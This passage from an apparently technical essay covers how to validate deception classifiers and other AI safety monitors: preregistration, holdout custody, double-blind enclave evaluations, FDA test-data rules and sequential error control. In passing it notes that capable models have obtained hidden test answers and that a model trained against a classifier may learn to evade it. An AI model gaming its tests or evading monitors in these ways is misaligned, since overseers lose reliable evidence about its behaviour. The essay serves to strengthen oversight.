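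Such a finding may still be luck. If the classifier really catches 85% of deceptive transcripts in each of ten topics, and the holdout has 20 such transcripts per topic, there is about an even chance that it will appear to catch 70% or less in at least one topic. The sensible response is to add human review for that topic immediately and run a preregistered test on new transcripts before deciding whether to retrain the classifier. Waiting for confirmation before adding review could let real deception through, while a false alarm would only take some of the reviewers' time.

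### Which claims gain most

Registration helps most when the holdout is small, several analyses are defensible and the developer wants a particular answer. All three conditions hold when a company claims that its classifier catches enough deception to block replies automatically. In the earlier example, 31 of 48 defensible analyses gave a pass, so a pass is much stronger evidence if the company chose the analysis in advance. If it can't settle on one analysis, it can register the whole set and a rule for combining the results, as Vaccaro suggests. A strict rule would require a pass in all 48, and the example classifier would fail.

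Preregistration also helps with comparisons between proxies. Without it, a developer who says a new probe beats an old one could have chosen the datasets, the metric and the version of the old probe to make this true. Preregistration also makes a failed validation harder to hide, provided the plan is public and somebody follows up on plans that never led to a report.

Preregistration adds very little to a claim that a classifier can be fooled. If a jailbreak works whenever anyone tries it, it doesn't matter how many others the attacker tried first. Preregistration also adds little when a result is too large for any reasonable choice of analysis to change. Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop on new prompts would remain under most exclusion rules, and preregistration wouldn't have shown whether leakage, style or labelling caused it. The claim that a proxy will work on real deception, or on next year's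 model, depends mainly on whether the test cases resemble the cases the proxy will be used on, and preregistration doesn't stop a developer from choosing an unrepresentative sample.

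## Keeping validation outcomes out of reach: custody, fresh samples and limits on looks

A developer who holds the 400 labelled transcripts can break any rule about their use without anyone noticing. For example, the developer could ask a seventh question when the limit is six, or score the classifier privately before registering the plan. Custody means giving the validation outcomes to someone else, who controls who may query them, returns only the agreed answers and logs every use.

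### What a custodian can enforce

Thresholdout, the Ladder and REUSE work only if the developer sees nothing but the permitted answers. An independent custodian can enforce this and refuse any query over the limit. Before a registered validation, the custodian can also check that the developer has filed the plan and that the classifier's hash matches the registered one. Without the transcripts, the developer can't run the test 20 times in secret and register after a pass.

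A score that the custodian mentions informally still counts as a query to the holdout. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends logging which version the custodian tested, which cases and scoring rules were used, and whether any result reached whoever produces the next version.

In escrow, a third party holds something and releases it only on agreed conditions. A company can put an analysis plan in escrow by depositing a sealed, dated copy, which the third party publishes on a fixed date. The company can keep its detection thresholds from attackers until then, but it can't hide the plan if the validation fails. The company or an outside evaluator can also put a test set in escrow by depositing the transcripts and labels. The third party runs each submitted classifier on the transcripts and returns only a pass or a fail.

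A custodian inside the company is cheaper but may report to the same managers who want the product released. An outside auditor is more independent, although an auditor paid by the developer may hope for repeat business. The custodian must also keep validation outcomes from the systems being tested, because capable models have obtained hidden test answers.

### A double-blind pilot

Outside custody is difficult when the evaluator's test prompts and the company's model must both stay secret. If the evaluator sends the prompts to the company's model over the internet, the company can read them. If the company sends its model to the evaluator, it risks losing control of a valuable asset. A contract can forbid the company to store the prompts, but the evaluator still has to trust that nobody stores them by accident.

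In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of a technical solution. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the Gemini model's weights and Google could not see the test prompts. Google DeepMind could not see the model's responses either, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software used in the test.

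The test ran inside a secure enclave, a computing environment whose memory the processor encrypts with a temporary key. Even the company that owns the computer can't read the key. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave on a cloud computer. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a hash of all the software it is running. The processor signs the hash with a key that depends on secrets built into the chip, and the manufacturer vouches for that key.
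3. Each party compares the hash with the one it expects. If they match, it uploads its model or its test prompts through an encrypted connection.
4. Each party reviews and approves the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they have agreed on.

The code review is awkward because the code may be secret too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party black out sections that use only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator knows without reading the hidden code that it can't leak the prompts.

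AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, used this set-up to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. An earlier trial in 2024 had used only public material, including five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side risked much.

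The guarantee was weaker in practice than in the design. Google's engineers couldn't remove all the proprietary functions from the model's code, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect or check against the list. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, because the build requires private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud provider, but here the cloud provider also owned the model. So AVERI still had to trust Google, though less than if it had sent the prompts in the ordinary way.

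The resources required are another limit. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, but say that legal agreements and code review took a lot of coordination. The pilot also used a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many.

A custodian could use the same method for the deception classifier. The developer uploads the locked classifier, the custodian uploads the 400 transcripts, and the enclave returns a pass or a fail. For a probe, the enclave would also have to run the monitored model, since the probe reads that model's activations. But the enclave hides only the transcripts, so the custodian still has to limit how many results the enclave returns.

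### Rules for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with software that marks possible polyps, lung nodules and other abnormalities on medical scans. Suitable scans are hard to collect, so manufacturers want to reuse them. In guidance from 2022, the FDA discourages this, because the software may become tuned to the test cases. It asks manufacturers who reuse cases anyway to adopt five controls:

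- Draw each test set at random from a larger database that keeps growing.
- Retire scans from outdated equipment.
- Set a small, fixed limit on how often each case can serve in a test.
- Keep everyone outside the assessment team, especially the software's developers, from seeing anything but summary results.
- Log who used the data, under what conditions and with what result.

The log has to include results that the manufacturer never reported to the FDA. A companion guideline on studies with doctors makes an exception for software that nobody has retrained since the last test, for example when only the on-screen marker has changed. The FDA says that new doctors who don't know the earlier results may then be enough.

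The FDA doesn't say how small the limit on uses should be. Suppose a custodian has 2,000 transcripts and allows each to be used in two tests. That is enough for ten tests of 400 transcripts each, while ten entirely new sets would need 4,000. Two test sets drawn at random from the full 2,000 would share 80 transcripts on average.

Manufacturers should also report results separately for reused and new cases, since a classifier that does better on the reused ones may have become tuned to them. With a small holdout, this comparison can detect only large effects. If the deception classifier gets 91% of 300 reused transcripts right and 84% of 100 new ones, the 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points. The FDA accepts that the margin will be wide and treats the comparison as a useful hint.

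Medical devices also change after they go on sale. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers planned changes to AI software. As Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, their expected effect, and how it will develop, validate and introduce them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application for each change. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* stresses that the manufacturer must make the changes exactly as planned. A developer can do much the same for a deception classifier by registering one validation procedure for a series of versions.

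### The Duke cancer predictors

Medicine also has a well-known example of what can happen without a locked test. From 2006, researchers at Duke University reported that patterns of gene activity in tumours could predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at another cancer centre, tried to reproduce the results and found basic errors, including swapped labels for drug-sensitive and drug-resistant tumours. By then Duke was already using the predictors to choose patients' treatment in trials, which it ended in 2010.

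The US Institute of Medicine reviewed the case and in 2012 recommended that developers lock a test, including every computational step, before validating it on independent samples. Where possible, the people running the test shouldn't learn the patients' outcomes until they have made all the predictions, which is easy to arrange if someone else holds the outcomes. Locking the test wouldn't have corrected the swapped labels, but the Institute also recommended making data and code available so that others could check them.

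### What carries over to safety proxies

A company could apply the lock, the access log, the limit on uses and the separation between developers and data to a deception classifier with few changes, but the incentives differ. Although the FDA's advice on test data isn't binding, a manufacturer has a strong reason to cooperate because it needs the agency's clearance to sell the device. Developers of deception classifiers generally don't need anyone's clearance to use one.

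The labels are also less certain. A biopsy can often show whether a growth is cancerous, but no equivalent test can show whether a model meant to deceive. Attackers also change their behaviour to avoid detection, as may a language model that a developer trains against the classifier, whereas tumours don't adapt to the software that looks for them. The FDA's experience is mostly with narrower tools, and in August 2026 it was still asking for views on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

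### What ten rounds of validation cost

The FDA prefers new cases for each new version. Using new cases removes adaptive overfitting, but repeated testing still raises the chance that some version passes by luck. If a developer applies the earlier registered plan to ten classifiers that each catch only 80% of deceptive transcripts, using fresh transcripts every time, the chance that at least one passes the sensitivity test is about 34%.

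A spending rule deals with this by fixing in advance how much of a total error risk each test may use. If the developer plans exactly ten tests and accepts a 5% risk overall, the Bonferroni correction gives each test 0.5%. Lonkar's rule is for a developer who doesn't know how many tests there will be. Test number j gets

share = 6α / (π² j²)

where α is the total risk. The shares add up to α however many tests follow, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. With a 5% total, the first test gets 3.0% and the tenth 0.03%. The developer can't restart the count after a failure, and has to freeze each version before anyone draws its test cases.

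Suppose the developer of the deception classifier expects ten rounds and wants to know the accuracy of all ten versions to within 10 points, with 95% confidence. The table compares fresh sets with one set that the custodian reuses in every round. The figures for the single set come from counting the possible histories of answers.

| Method | Transcripts needed | What the developer may learn between rounds |
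|---|---|---|
| Fresh set each round, equal shares | 3,000 | Everything, including which cases the classifier got wrong |
| Fresh set each round, Lonkar's shares | 3,600 | The same, and further rounds can follow |
| One set, exact scores | 3,900 | The score |
| One set, pass or fail | 531 | Pass or fail |
| One set, stopping at the first pass | 300 | That every version so far has failed |

If the developer needs exact scores, a reused set must contain more transcripts than ten fresh sets combined, at least with this way of calculating the guarantee. If pass/fail answers are enough, the reused set needs less than a fifth as many transcripts as the ten fresh sets. The difference matters when deception is rare, because collecting deceptive transcripts then takes many runs. If half of the transcripts must be deceptive, and the monitored model deceives as rarely as GPT-6 Astra did in Zhang and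 colleagues' tests, the ten fresh sets would take about 87,000 runs and the single pass/fail set about 15,400.

Fresh sets have two advantages that the totals don't reflect. After each round the developer can read the errors and add the transcripts to the training data, so by the tenth round they have 2,700 more development cases. A leak also spoils only one round, instead of undermining every later result as it would with a single reused set. For a developer who can't obtain 3,000 transcripts, I think the best compromise is to use one set for pass/fail answers during development and keep another sealed for the final decision.

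Lonkar's own sample sizes are far larger. With three metrics in the plan, detecting an improvement 10 points above the required minimum takes 84,564 cases per metric in the first test and 158,247 in the tenth, or about 1.3 million per metric over ten rounds. These figures are conservative. Lonkar assumes that an AI judge or some other imperfect evaluator scores most cases, and checks it against a more trusted procedure on a separate sample for every new version, because a new version may get higher scores from the judge without being better. These checks use four-fifths of the cases.

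In Lonkar's simulation, the judge overrated candidates by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least one harmful change got through in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns without the check, and in none with it. With 5,000 cases in each sample, however, the procedure also rejected about a third of the beneficial changes. When the sample for checking the judge came from a different population, in which the judge seemed much less biased, harmful changes got through every time. The simulated effects are invented, but they illustrate why fresh transcripts are little use if their labels are wrong.

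### Looking early at one locked classifier

A developer may also want to check results while the transcripts for a single test are still coming in. If they run an ordinary 5% significance test after each of five equal batches, the overall false-alarm rate rises to about 14%. Group-sequential designs, which are common in medical trials, keep the overall rate at 5% by setting a stricter significance threshold at each planned look. Some use the same threshold at every look, about 1.6% for five looks. Others set very strict thresholds at the early looks and keep most of the 5% for the end.

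In the earlier registration example, an unplanned second look after one false alarm in 299 honest transcripts raised the risk of passing a bad classifier from 5% to 7.6%. The developer could have kept the risk at 5% by planning both looks from the start. Under one such plan, the classifier passes if it raises no false alarms in the first 368 transcripts, or at most one in 497. A classifier that flags 1% of honest transcripts then has a 2.5% chance of passing at the first look and another 2.5% at the second. This plan needs 69 more transcripts at the first look and 24 more at the second than the unplanned looks did.

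A confidence sequence allows any number of looks, at times that nobody has to plan. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value:

P(|p̂ₙ − p| ≤ εₙ for every n) ≥ 0.95

Here p̂ₙ is the error rate after n transcripts and p is the true rate. The simplest version divides the 5% among sample sizes with the same formula that Lonkar uses to divide it among candidates. After 400 transcripts, its margin is 14.2 points, compared with 6.8 for a single planned test. Sharper versions reduce the 14.2 to about 10. Confidence sequences work well for monitoring a classifier after release, when people check the results daily and want to be able to act at any time.

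Both methods assume the classifier stays the same while the data accumulate. If the developer changes it after an early look, the new version needs a new test and its own share of the error budget.

### Replacing a holdout

The custodian eventually has to retire a holdout, because the developer has used up the permitted queries, some transcripts have leaked, or the company has replaced the monitored model. The retired transcripts can become development data. The replacement set needs to be checked for overlap with the training data, as the old one was, and results on the two sets are not directly comparable.

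Suppose the old classifier scored 90% on the old set and its successor scores 84% on the new one. The successor may be worse, or the new transcripts may be harder. Small differences in how people choose cases can change scores substantially, as when Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet.

To separate these explanations, the custodian can also run the old classifier on the new set. If it also scores 84%, the successor is probably about as good, but the new set isn't necessarily harder, because the old classifier's 90% may partly reflect adaptive overfitting. Testing a third classifier that nobody has tuned on either set avoids this problem. If its score is also 6 points lower on the new set, the new transcripts are probably harder, since with 400 in each set, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 5 points.

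The custodian can avoid most of the difficulty problem by collecting one large batch, having people label it all by one rule, and dividing it at random into sealed sets, which then differ only by chance. Once the monitored model changes, though, even the unopened sets are out of date. Another option is to replace a quarter of the 400 transcripts after each round. Ten rounds then take 1,300 transcripts, and the 300 carried over each time let the custodian compare each result with the last. The proxy may already be tuned to those 300, so the custodian should report their results separately, as the FDA recommends.

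Small losses can also add up when the developer compares each new classifier only with the one before. Lonkar suggests keeping a fixed reference version and running a "bridge test" on fresh data before replacing it. If each new reference may be up to 2 points worse than the last, and the current classifier may be up to 2 points worse than the newest reference, the current classifier could be 12 points worse than the original reference after five replacements. The limits add up like this only if all the tests draw on the same population of cases, so the custodian should avoid replacing the reference classifier and changing the kind of transcripts in the holdout at the same time.
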